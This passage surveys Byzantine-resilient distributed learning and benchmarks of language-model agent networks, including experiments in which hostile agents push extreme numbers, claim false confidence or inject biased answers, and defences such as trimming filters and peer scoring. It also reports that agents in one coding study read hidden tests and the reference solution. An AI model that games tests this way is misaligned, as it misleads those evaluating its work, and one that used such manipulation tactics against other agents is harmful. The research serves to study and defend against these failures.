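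The weights in the average that the rule imitates must add up to 1 for every sender as well as for every receiver. Otherwise the agents minimise a total in which some agents' costs count more than others', as under the plain-mean rule. IOS meets this requirement if each agent's F largest weights on neighbours add up to less than 1/3. It does so because any weight that a hostile neighbour would have had in effect returns to the agent itself.

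If there are N normal agents, Wu and colleagues show that the error that remains after long training is at most of order

(ρ²N + χ²)(σ² + δ²)

multiplied by a factor that depends on the network. Here χ² measures how unbalanced the weights are, σ² is the noise in the gradients, and δ² measures how much the agents' gradients differ because their data differ. Averaging gradients over time can remove the noise term, but it does not remove δ². If agents have different data, their models lie further apart, and an attacker can place a harmful model inside that spread, where no rule can recognise it as an outlier. A rule that discards extreme models also loses normal agents with unusual data, just as the filter ignored agent 1 in the four-agent example.

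The theory's guarantee that the normal agents' models stay close together is conservative, because it requires ρ to be below a limit that shrinks as N grows. With the bound on ρ that Wu and colleagues prove for IOS, a complete network with one attacker needs about 9,200 normal agents to meet this limit, while their main experiments had ten.

### Experiments

Those experiments trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten normal and two Byzantine agents. In the harder version, each normal agent had images of only one digit, so an agent working alone could classify just 10% of the test images correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of the normal agents, in per cent:

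| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |
| Median of each number | 77.6 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| Self-centred clipping | 91.7 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 |

In the sign-flipping attack, hostile agents send the average of the normal models multiplied by −1. In the isolation attack, they send models that make a plain average equal to the receiver's own model, as if it had no neighbours. The "a little is enough" attack shifts the average slightly, within the usual spread of the normal models. Plain averaging performs better than IOS under this attack, probably because the shift does little harm, while IOS discards normal models and with them what they have learned about particular digits.

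When every agent had images of all ten digits, most of the robust rules kept accuracy above 85% under every attack. But an agent working alone reached 90.2%, so cooperation could add only about 1.5 percentage points. In a separate test with 20 normal agents and one digit per agent, IOS performed well as long as there were fewer than seven attackers. Unbalanced weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in a network designed to show their effect.

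Harder tasks leave a larger gap to the baseline. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) tested four robust rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 17 workers, uneven data and very noisy gradients. Averaging gradients over time (momentum) improved all four under three attacks, but none matched the baseline. The test networks are also small. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) used 4 to 13 nodes, of which at most about a third were hostile. Some hostile nodes sent different updates to different neighbours or planted hidden triggers in the training data. Some tests ran on Raspberry Pi computers.

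### Asking random peers

Methods for fixed networks generally need many links. El Mrini and colleagues note that, with b attackers, several of these methods need a network that stays connected after losing any 2b − 1 agents. They instead have each agent ask s randomly chosen agents for their models in every round and combine those models with its own using a robust rule. Because agents choose whom to ask, attackers cannot send harmful models to everyone in every round.

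Each normal agent must draw enough peers that none ever gets a majority of attackers. This number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. If 20% of the agents are hostile and training takes 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 296 peers for a group of 1,000 and 400 for a group of a million, with 99% certainty. For a group of 100 it gives 262, more than there are agents, so it is useful only for large groups. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% attackers, the method was about as accurate as methods in which every agent communicates with every other, and used far fewer messages. The agents need a common clock, a way to reach any other agent, and a bound on the number of attackers. The remaining error again grows with the attackers' share and the differences between the agents' data.

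### When cooperation is worth the risk

The *generalisation error* is the difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, show that without attackers their bound on this error is inversely proportional to the total number of samples. Attackers add to the bound a term of the same form as the training error above, (4ρ²N + χ²)(σ² + δ²). This term does not depend on the number of samples, so collecting more good data does not reduce it.

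An agent that trains alone avoids this term but has only its own samples, which may not represent the whole. Training alone is better when all agents' data come from the same distribution and each agent has plenty, while cooperation is better, even with attackers, when the data differ a lot and each agent has few samples. Ye and colleagues tested the second case on MNIST with ten agents, two of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. An agent that trained alone had a much larger generalisation error than the cooperating agents. The proofs cover strongly convex costs, but the question remains open for general non-convex costs, such as those of neural networks.

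### Sharing resources under attack

Some groups don't need to agree on a common value. Power stations, for example, each choose their own output, and only the total has to match demand. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, protect such groups by filtering charges per unit of output instead of the outputs themselves. Each station keeps its own charge, as in the dual methods described earlier. The charge rises when the station produces more than its share of demand and falls when it produces less. The station adjusts its output to its own costs and this charge, then averages the charge with its neighbours' charges.

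A hostile station that reports a very high charge can make its neighbours cut production until there is a shortage. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the averaging step with rules such as IOS and self-centred clipping, and add a second clipping step that adapts to the messages received. Their example is a day of power generation, with 288 decisions made five minutes apart as demand and wind change.

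Performance has two measures, the accumulated extra cost compared with the best possible decision in each period and the accumulated mismatch with demand. Without attackers, suitable methods keep both totals growing more slowly than time, so the average per period approaches zero. With Byzantine stations, both can grow in proportion to time, and Wang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. A better aggregation rule lowers the average loss per period but cannot bring it to zero.

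## How well networks of language-model agents coordinate

In all the methods so far, a designer worked out the rule and the agents only ran it. A *language-model agent* is a program that passes its instructions and incoming messages to a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and sends out the text the model writes. It gets a task in plain words instead of a rule. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of such agents can find a working rule themselves when each can talk only to its neighbours.

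### Old tasks in plain words

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests coordination with five tasks from the theory of distributed algorithms. Four of them appeared in the section on local information: colouring with one more colour than the largest degree, maximal matching, leader election and vertex cover, which here must be minimal, so that no agent can be removed without leaving a link uncovered. The fifth is consensus, in which all agents must announce the same value, 0 or 1.

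The agents worked on 27 networks with 4, 8 or 16 members. Nine were small-world networks, nine were scale-free, and nine joined nearby points on a plane. All agents in a network used the same model. Each got a name, its neighbours' names, the total number of agents and the number of rounds, which puts them on rung 3 with unique names. They had 2D + 1 rounds for leader election and consensus, where D is the network's diameter, and four to six rounds for the other tasks, depending on network size. A group solved a task only if all its answers fitted together, so one wrong agent among 16 meant failure.

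The table gives the share of attempts that groups solved, for six of the ten models:

| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader | Consensus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
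| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, scored between 0.34 and 0.68 overall. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, but coordination tests have been slow to adopt them. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (September 2026), which builds on the same code, still used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of its three models.

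The high consensus scores are weak evidence of coordination because the agents have no starting values, so the rule "always announce 0" solves the task without any messages. The lower bound of half the diameter applies only when the agents must choose a value that one of them held at the start. Leader election is a fairer test, although agents with names can solve it in D rounds by the name-forwarding method of the first section.

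Groups did worse on the other three tasks, even though these need far fewer rounds in theory, so a shortage of rounds was probably not the problem. To agree on a leader, agents only have to spread one name, but to colour a network, neighbours have to make different choices at the same time, which is hard unless they follow the same procedure. Grötschla and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents sometimes settled on a procedure too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what neighbours told them, including wrong statements about the network. Some agents noticed that two others had picked the same colour and helped them resolve the conflict.

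*LoopBench* (2025) tests symmetry breaking by having rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents colour themselves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 55–72% on the test's "proximity" measure, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored close to zero.

### Up to 100 agents

Grötschla and colleagues also ran one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 81 networks of 20 to 100 agents. Its scores fell steadily as the networks grew and were near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. The round limit does not explain this, because every task in these runs allowed 2D + 1 rounds, and about D rounds are enough for any solvable task when agents have names. A short conventional program could therefore have solved all five tasks.

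All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the drop. If each of 100 agents independently gets its part right 99% of the time, the whole group succeeds in only 37% of attempts. At 97% per agent, the group succeeds in 5%.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, reran the five tasks with 4 to 100 agents and gave partial credit on colouring, matching and vertex cover. At 100 agents, colouring still scored 0.98 on small-world networks, 0.97 on scale-free ones and 0.81 on planar ones. Matching scored 0.68 on small-world and scale-free networks and zero on planar ones. So large groups can get most of a colouring right even when a fully correct one is rare.

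By contrast, only the network in which every agent could talk to every other reached consensus consistently, and it took three rounds at any size. With 100 agents, this used 2.6 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A small-world network of the same size used 15 rounds and 10.7 million tokens without reaching consensus.

Orogat and colleagues conclude that coordination depends on the network's shape, not the agents' intelligence. Their test cannot rule out an effect of intelligence, because they used the same model throughout. Agents in their small-world and scale-free networks never elected a leader, at any network size. In the earlier tests on the same three kinds of network, success in leader election ranged from 0.19 to 1.00 depending on the model. A network's shape does determine how many rounds agents need, but Orogat and colleagues also set their round limit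 by the 2D + 1 formula, which gives agents with a good procedure enough time.

*CypherMAS* (November 2026) describes a harder test of relaying information. Each of 25 agents has an encrypted text that another agent must decrypt, and requests and answers can pass only between neighbours. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b never got all 25 texts decrypted on a chain, star, ring or bipartite network, in three runs each.

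### Gathering facts and combining them

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination when any agent can reach any other. It split the data for 30 calculations among 2 to 100 agents, which could message individuals, broadcast to everyone or share files. Every agent had to end up with the complete correct answer. Testing three models with every combination of group size and channel took 1,620 runs.

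The tasks have three levels. On the first, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. On the second, such as running totals, each agent mainly needs results from the agents next to it in a sequence. On the third, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average success rate of 36.9%, ahead of gpt-oss-120b with 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B with 8.2%. DeepSeek's success rates in per cent were:

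| Agents | Collecting | Sequence | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 14.3 | 0 |

Harder arithmetic only partly explains the teams' low scores. On the all-to-all tasks with the data for ten agents, a single copy of gpt-oss-120b given all of it was right 60% of the time, compared with 9% for the team. The team scores in this comparison are up to twice the paper's own averages for the same model, so the exact gap is uncertain, and it is larger if the averages are right. A single agent also struggles as the data grow. With the data for 100 agents, it succeeded on only 20% of the collecting tasks, and the team on 10%.

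The agents often found a sensible pattern of contact without being told to. When they looked for a maximum, they sent nearly all messages to agent 0, which acted as a collector. For running totals, they wrote mostly to the agents next to them. For sorting, they wrote to almost everyone, but a few agents sent most of the messages.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information they need but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek had a partial score of 88% on the collecting tasks but a success rate of 62%. This gap is weak evidence because the partial score on these tasks is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the correct one. It can be high when most of the team is right and a few members are wrong.

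Liu and colleagues classified the logs of about 300 runs, half of which had succeeded. In 86 runs, agents received all the data but combined it incorrectly, for example by answering 619 instead of 620. In 90 runs, the agents ended with different answers. One team of 100 produced 12 different values for a checksum, although 86 of its members agreed. The most common failure, in 112 runs, was that agents answered before they had gathered data from enough others. One agent heard from 28 of 100 and submitted 208 when the answer was 114. An agent that knows the size of its team can avoid this by counting how many others have reported, as the named agents do under the stopping rule in the section on local information.

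Agents also send fewer messages per teammate as teams grow. In a team of two, each DeepSeek agent sent the other nearly three messages, while an agent in a team of 100 sent about 14 in total, with 99 possible recipients.

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied how agents combine their work in teams of 8 to 512, including teams in which each agent could contact only some of the others. They took tasks from existing tests of coding, planning, reasoning and question answering, and enlarged them for larger teams. They recorded 1.5 million steps and sorted them by type, such as handing out a subtask, revising a claim, contradicting a claim or merging several claims into one.

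The first three types of step open new lines of work, and only merging closes them. When little work followed from a claim, small teams made about 21 merges for every 100 steps that opened new lines. In teams of 512, the most heavily worked claims got about seven merges per 100 such steps. Runs with the most activity failed 68% of the time, and the failed ones contained more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones.

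Activity also became concentrated, although all agents in a team were copies of the same model. Agents were more likely to work on claims that others had already worked on, much as new nodes in a Barabási–Albert network are more likely to link to well-connected ones. In the largest teams, the busiest tenth of the active agents did about a third of the work.

Agents that average avoid this problem because they combine what they have heard in every update. Language-model agents have to decide to combine results, and in large teams they seldom do. Venkatesh and Cui tried to correct this with a rule that makes agents merge existing results when too many lines of work are open. The rule raised success by 2% to 12% relative to the same teams without it, with the largest gains where the imbalance had been worst. This supports their explanation, but most of the failures remain. The models they name,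 such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, are old and small, so newer models may merge more readily.

### Conventions from chance meetings

Groups coordinate much better when any common value is acceptable. Researchers study this case with the *naming game*, in which agents must settle on a word for an object. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) describes the basic model. Two agents meet, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both agents forget all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Many words circulate at first, but in the end only one remains.

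In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had 24 language-model agents play a version of this game. In each round, two random agents each picked a name from a pool of ten. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five meetings. They had no incentive to agree as a population, but the groups reliably settled on a shared name, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports.

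This experiment requires less of its agents than any other in this section. They need no map, no count of the group and no plan, which places the experiment on rung 1. However, each agent must be able to meet any other in the group, as in the original version of push-sum.

In a small group of agents, chance decides which word the group agrees on, but in a large group random variation averages out and the model's slight preference decides. In experiments also described in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Flint and colleagues had four models choose between two words, using eleven different pairs. For large populations, they measured once how likely each model was to choose each word after a given history, then had simulated agents choose with those probabilities instead of running the models at every meeting. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word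 for a given model and pair.

So a large group of identical agents can agree perfectly on something that reflects their training and nothing they have observed. A shared preference may also help explain the scores on the five classical tasks, because it helps copies of one model announce the same value but makes it harder for neighbours to choose different colours.

Any of these simulated agents could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead put them on networks for up to 100,000 rounds and counted populations that had not settled by then as failures. The time to agreement also depends strongly on the network in the basic model.

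### Building the algorithm into the agents

*Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (Seely, Cupiał and Jones, 2026) builds a coordination rule into its agents instead of leaving them to find one. The agents are small neural networks, not language models. For Sudoku there are 27, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 box. Each starts by seeing its own nine cells, and two agents are neighbours if they share a cell. No two agents are more than three hops apart.

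The agents run ADMM, the method from the section on shared costs in which each agent solves its own small problem and remembers past disagreement. Training on solved puzzles determines both the cost each agent minimises and what neighbours compare. A row and a column share only one cell, so they have to agree only on that cell. A mathematical structure called a *sheaf* records what each pair has to agree on.

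With this method, the agents solved 92.6% of the test puzzles. Seely and colleagues compared them with a network of the same size and links, in which training could freely shape the messages and updates. That network solved 10.7%, and a version with four times as many parameters solved 34.7%. When the ADMM agents had to agree with their neighbours on everything, they solved only 6.1%.

In the winning version, however, the agents reconcile their proposals by the *conjugate gradient* method, which chooses each step using sums over all agents. When they used only neighbours' values, with momentum, they still solved 98% of mazes but no Sudokus. The agents could compute the sums by the tree scheme from the first section, which is fast when everyone is within three hops but slow in a large network.

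Agents trained on mazes 19 squares wide solved 99.9% of new mazes of that size, but only 4.5% of mazes four times as wide. Sakana AI, the company behind the work, reports that the maze agents needed to send only 5 numbers over each link, compared with 42 in the rival network.

The 93% and 11% are not direct evidence about language-model agents, because neither system contains one. Seely and colleagues trained all 27 agents together, with access to the correct solutions, for one kind of puzzle, whereas a language-model agent can take on a new task from a description. Still, the comparison shows how much a proven procedure can add when the agents, the links and the amount of training data stay the same. The transcripts of the five classical tasks suggest that language-model agents also lack a shared procedure.

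### How working teams are organised

Agent teams that do practical work are rarely organised like the networks in these tests. Orogat and colleagues describe the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and OpenHands as systems in which one agent hands out subtasks to others. The links form a tree, and each agent communicates only with the agent that gave it work and those it gives work to. A tree suits the collecting tasks above, but it has the weaknesses of any scheme with a master.

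General toolkits for building agent teams have no built-in way for agents to exchange messages over several rounds with only their neighbours on an arbitrary network, so Orogat and colleagues had to add this themselves.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) studied teams of agents that could organise themselves. The study covered 1,902 runs in which 1 to 16 agents wrote a program together in Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any agent could message any other, and in most settings they could also leave notes in shared files.

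The task determined which agents messaged each other. In one task, each agent held part of a specification, and nearly every agent messaged every other. In the other, each agent owned some steps of a processing chain, and links were sparse. With 16 agents on a chain of 16 steps, each agent had on average 0.28 direct-message partners out of a possible 15, and teams relied on broadcasts instead. Naming one agent as coordinator did not make it a hub and did not reliably improve success.

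Shared files replaced many messages. On the first task, requiring agents in teams of eight to coordinate only through files cut the text they wrote by about 42%. On the second task, the same requirement added work. A file that everyone can read is a form of global memory, which the methods in the earlier sections don't use.

The specification had four parts, so a team of eight had four extra agents with nothing to contribute. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

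The success rates in these runs should be treated with caution because many agents read the hidden tests and the reference solution. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important settings in 244 further runs with the tests and solution sealed off, and the results about coordinators and shared files held.

One failure resembles the classical agreement problem. In an eight-step calculation with one agent per step, all ten teams failed on the same point: whether to round after every step or once at the end. They discussed this in every run but never settled it. The choice involved two neighbouring steps, so neither step's agent could make it alone, and no agent had a rule for choosing between two proposals.

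## Language-model agents with faulty or hostile members

The ten teams that never agreed on how to round had only cooperative members. In practice, a member may run a weaker model, make mistakes, or follow instructions from someone who wants the group to fail. Researchers have begun to test whether the normal members of a group of language-model agents can still agree on a number, as control engineers do with sensors.

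### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

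A conventional program solves this in one round if nobody is hostile, for example by adopting the lowest number it hears. The agents ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 runs without attackers they succeeded less than half the time:

| Runs without attackers | Success |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
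| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that attackers might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

The choice of model made a much larger difference than group size. Mentioning possible attackers lowered the success rate and doubled the time to agreement, although no attackers were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four attackers in a group with eight honest agents running the larger model, with 25 runs per setting. Each attacker had to send everyone the same message, so these were malicious agents as defined in the earlier sections, not fully Byzantine ones. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. Most failures were runs that never finished, and the groups rarely agreed on a wrong number.

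The rules of the game probably explain some of this stalling. With four attackers among twelve agents, the two thirds needed to stop is eight votes, so if the attackers never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round. Warned agents are also told that all agents must propose the same number to win, although the game requires this only of the honest ones. An agent that takes the instruction literally will wait for an attacker that never agrees.

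Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, removed the voting and the justifications. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B exchanged only numbers for a fixed number of rounds, and each saw only the numbers from the previous round. They succeeded if all fifteen held the same number at the end. Some attackers pushed the numbers up and others down.

The 3F + 1 bound allows for seven attackers beside fifteen honest agents. The agents often failed with far fewer, so a rule that works exists but the models did not find it. Anand and Pappas then added a trimming filter, a relative of W-MSR that removes the F highest and F lowest numbers before the model sees the list. The model still chooses its own next number. When they set F to 6 whatever the real number of attackers, ten runs per setting gave:

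| Attackers | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helps even when there are no attackers. With F = 6, it removes 12 of the 15 numbers and leaves the model a short list of similar middle values, so part of the gain may come from making the task easier. Setting F too high prevented agreement in the two triangles described in the section on faulty neighbours, but it does not when every agent hears all the others, because they all keep nearly the same middle values.

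With F set correctly, the filter kept success near 100% even with more than seven attackers. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst possible attacker. These attackers moved towards the extremes, and trimming removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could pass the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

On a network with some links missing, where agreement is theoretically possible with up to four attackers, the agents mostly succeeded without the filter, and adding it helped little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's dense links. That explanation is doubtful, because unfiltered agents often failed on the complete network, which is denser.

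Neither experiment gives much evidence about stronger models. The jump from 16% to 67% between two sizes of Qwen suggests larger models might do far better. The samples are also small. With two attackers and no filter, the Llama agents succeeded in 4 of 10 runs when they had 10 rounds, 7 of 10 with 20 rounds and 2 of 10 with 30, which looks like noise. Agreeing on a number in which no agent has a stake is also easier than agreeing on a plan.

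### Why trimming does not work on text

A trimming filter relies on two properties of numbers that text lacks. Numbers have an order, so an agent can tell which values are extreme, and any value between two acceptable ones is usually acceptable too. For example, a temperature halfway between two safe ones is also safe, but half of one software design combined with half of another may not run.

Averaging can fail even for numerical answers when a question has only one correct answer. Suppose three agents multiply 17 by 24 and answer 408, 408 and 398. Their average is 404.7, a wrong answer that no agent proposed. The correct answer may also be the outlier if most of the agents have made the same mistake. Defences for text therefore usually judge an answer's quality rather than its distance from the other answers.

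**Scoring by a panel.** In DecentLLMs, the system described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score them. Each evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and sound logic. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the individual score lists. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

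In one example with nine evaluators, the eight honest ones gave the best answer 88.8 points on average and a hostile one gave it 0. The mean of all nine scores was 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2, so the hostile score barely affected it.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 hard multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which the group votes on a leader's answer. However, Jo and Park did not run those two methods in full but assumed that the leader's answer ranked a third or half of the way down the list, and the gap depends on that assumption. In a test on a single question, eight honest evaluators kept the right result against up to six hostile ones, but adding a seventh hostile evaluator changed the result.

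The main weakness is the scoring, which in the example above gave one wrong answer 83.0 points and one correct answer only 55.6. The hostile workers were also easy to spot, because their answers contained advertisements and altered numbers. The design needs links between all workers and all evaluators, so it does not suit agents that hear only a few neighbours.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) have each agent attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The confidence comes either from asking the model or from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. With the classifier, groups of seven chose the right answer every time, although six members were "Byzantine".

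This is not a clear violation of the 3F + 1 bound, because the six were not trying to deceive anyone. They ran a slightly weaker model that answered as well as it could and reported its actual confidence. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, selected so that the stronger model tended to be right and the weaker one wrong.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. In groups of seven agents, each linked to all the others, one agent gave answers from a weaker model and always claimed full confidence. The agents' average accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 62% to 0%.

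**Scoring by the receiver.** Lee and colleagues' own method is the closest to W-MSR. Each agent uses its model to score its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It then rewrites its answer using the rest, and repeats this for six rounds. An agent needs only F and its neighbours' messages. On the same AIME problems, average accuracy barely changed, from 61% at the start to 59%.

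The method requires an (F + 1)-robust network. Lee and colleagues prove that every agent then keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and that the remaining links still let information spread from some agent to all others. They do not prove that the group reaches agreement or a correct answer, which depends on the model's judgement. A wrong answer that looks convincing passes the filter, and an overconfident agent may discard correct answers.

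In the test with the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, four agents worked alongside three attackers on problems from another mathematics competition, HMMT. The four agents solved every problem when working alone. With the attackers present, their accuracy was 10% under confidence weighting and 93% under receiver scoring, so they would have done better by ignoring one another. Weaker agents have more to gain from communicating. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, agents running a small Qwen model improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. All the tests used seven or nine agents and one kind of attack.

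*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) measures disagreement between language-model agents by turning their positions into numbers. Five agents with different roles had to agree on a software plan, and each summarised its position as six numbers between 0 and 1, for example on the type of database. A controlling program measured how far the agents were from their average. It let all the agents talk to each other while disagreement was high and switched them to a ring network once disagreement fell below a threshold.

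| Rounds to agreement (thousands of tokens) | Switching | Everyone linked | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 9 (42) | 12 (68) | 17 (61) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 (92) | 9 (95) | 18 (88) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (85) | 9 (108, over budget) | 13 (81) |

The token counts for Gemini and Claude are scaled down, so they are comparable only within a row. The fully linked Claude group ran out of its 100,000-token budget just before reaching the target.

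The theory for this method assumes that agents average with fixed weights, but Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas could only ask the models to follow them. With exact averaging, each fully linked round would have cut disagreement to a quarter of its previous level, but the Claude agents cut it only to about three quarters. Agents that were not told to compromise often moved further apart.

These tests included no attackers. Monitoring would reveal a group that is stalling, the usual failure in the game of Berdoz and colleagues, but not one that is being led astray, because when agents average, a stubborn member also brings the measured disagreement to zero. The controlling program also needs global knowledge, since it has to see every agent's position.

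### Which network shapes hold up best

Studies of network shape seem to contradict each other. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into six existing systems, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on tasks such as coding and translation. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, flat teams, in which all agents talk to each other, lost 10.5%, and linear chains lost 23.7%. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), however, flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, while hierarchical and sequential teams succeeded in only 3.2% and 3.3%.

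Zhou and colleagues dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents that worked correctly, whereas Huang and colleagues tested systems with a faulty agent. In Zhou's study, flat teams did better mainly when the fault hit the last step, in which an agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it, because the evidence could still reach the checker by another route. For faults at earlier steps, the three team shapes differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. In Huang's hierarchical systems, the top agent was never the faulty one, and it also had more than one source because it compared several versions of the answer.

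Both results therefore fit the classical condition on separate routes, since one spare route can make up for a lost message but not for a false one. Consistent with this, flat teams outperformed the others by about 67 percentage points when the last message was missing and by about 42 when its content was corrupted.

Extra routes cannot help if the fault goes unnoticed. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, 21% of failures gave no immediate sign, rising to 76% when part of a message was missing. To catch unnoticed errors, Huang and colleagues added an agent that checks messages and instructed all agents to challenge what they receive. Together, these measures recovered up to 96% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems.

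In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in decisions such as whether a patient will return to hospital. This altered later decisions most in chains and rings, and least in fully linked networks and meshes. In a star, a biased answer had more effect when it came from the centre.

The results of Zheng and colleagues show the importance of the centre more starkly. With their activation classifier and only one strong agent among seven, the share of agents that ended with the right answer was:

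| Network | Agents with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Fully linked | 100% |
| Star, strong agent at the centre | 100% |
| Tree, layered or random | 57% |
| Chain | 43% |
| Star, weak agent at the centre | 29% |

These figures match the share of the seven agents that can give the strong agent's answer after one step, counting the strong agent itself and those that hear from it directly. That share is three sevenths in a chain and two sevenths in a star with a weak centre. The table therefore measures how far a good answer spreads in one step. An agent that lied confidently from the same position would spread its answer just as far.

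More links help when agents compare what they receive but do harm when agents simply adopt it, so dense networks are not always safer. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier studies in which fully linked networks were particularly vulnerable to attacks that spread from agent to agent. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors and still pass on useful information.

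*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models an attacker's influence with an averaging rule in which agents also keep some weight on their original beliefs. Suppose an attacker at the centre of a star network always holds belief 1, and an outer agent starts at 0 and averages equally between its own current belief and the centre's. The outer agent ends at 1 if it puts no weight on its original belief, at 0.67 if it always keeps a weight of 20% on it, and at 0.33 if it keeps 50%. The same weight would also stop the outer agent from fully adopting the centre's belief when the centre is right.

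What agents know about the network can matter as much as its shape. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a game in which each earned 10 points if all four cooperated, 3 for opting out, and nothing for cooperating when someone else opted out. Each could send one word before choosing. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when they knew that they could hear only their neighbours on a ring, and in every round when they had the same restricted view but did not know it.

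The second version of the instructions also left out the number of players, so the restricted view may not explain the whole difference. Even when all the agents could hear each other, cooperation was 70% with the original instructions and 100% with the shortened ones. El Mir and colleagues suspect that agents who learn of players they cannot hear start to doubt those players' intentions. Berdoz and colleagues' warning about attackers had a similar effect, lowering agreement when no attackers were present.
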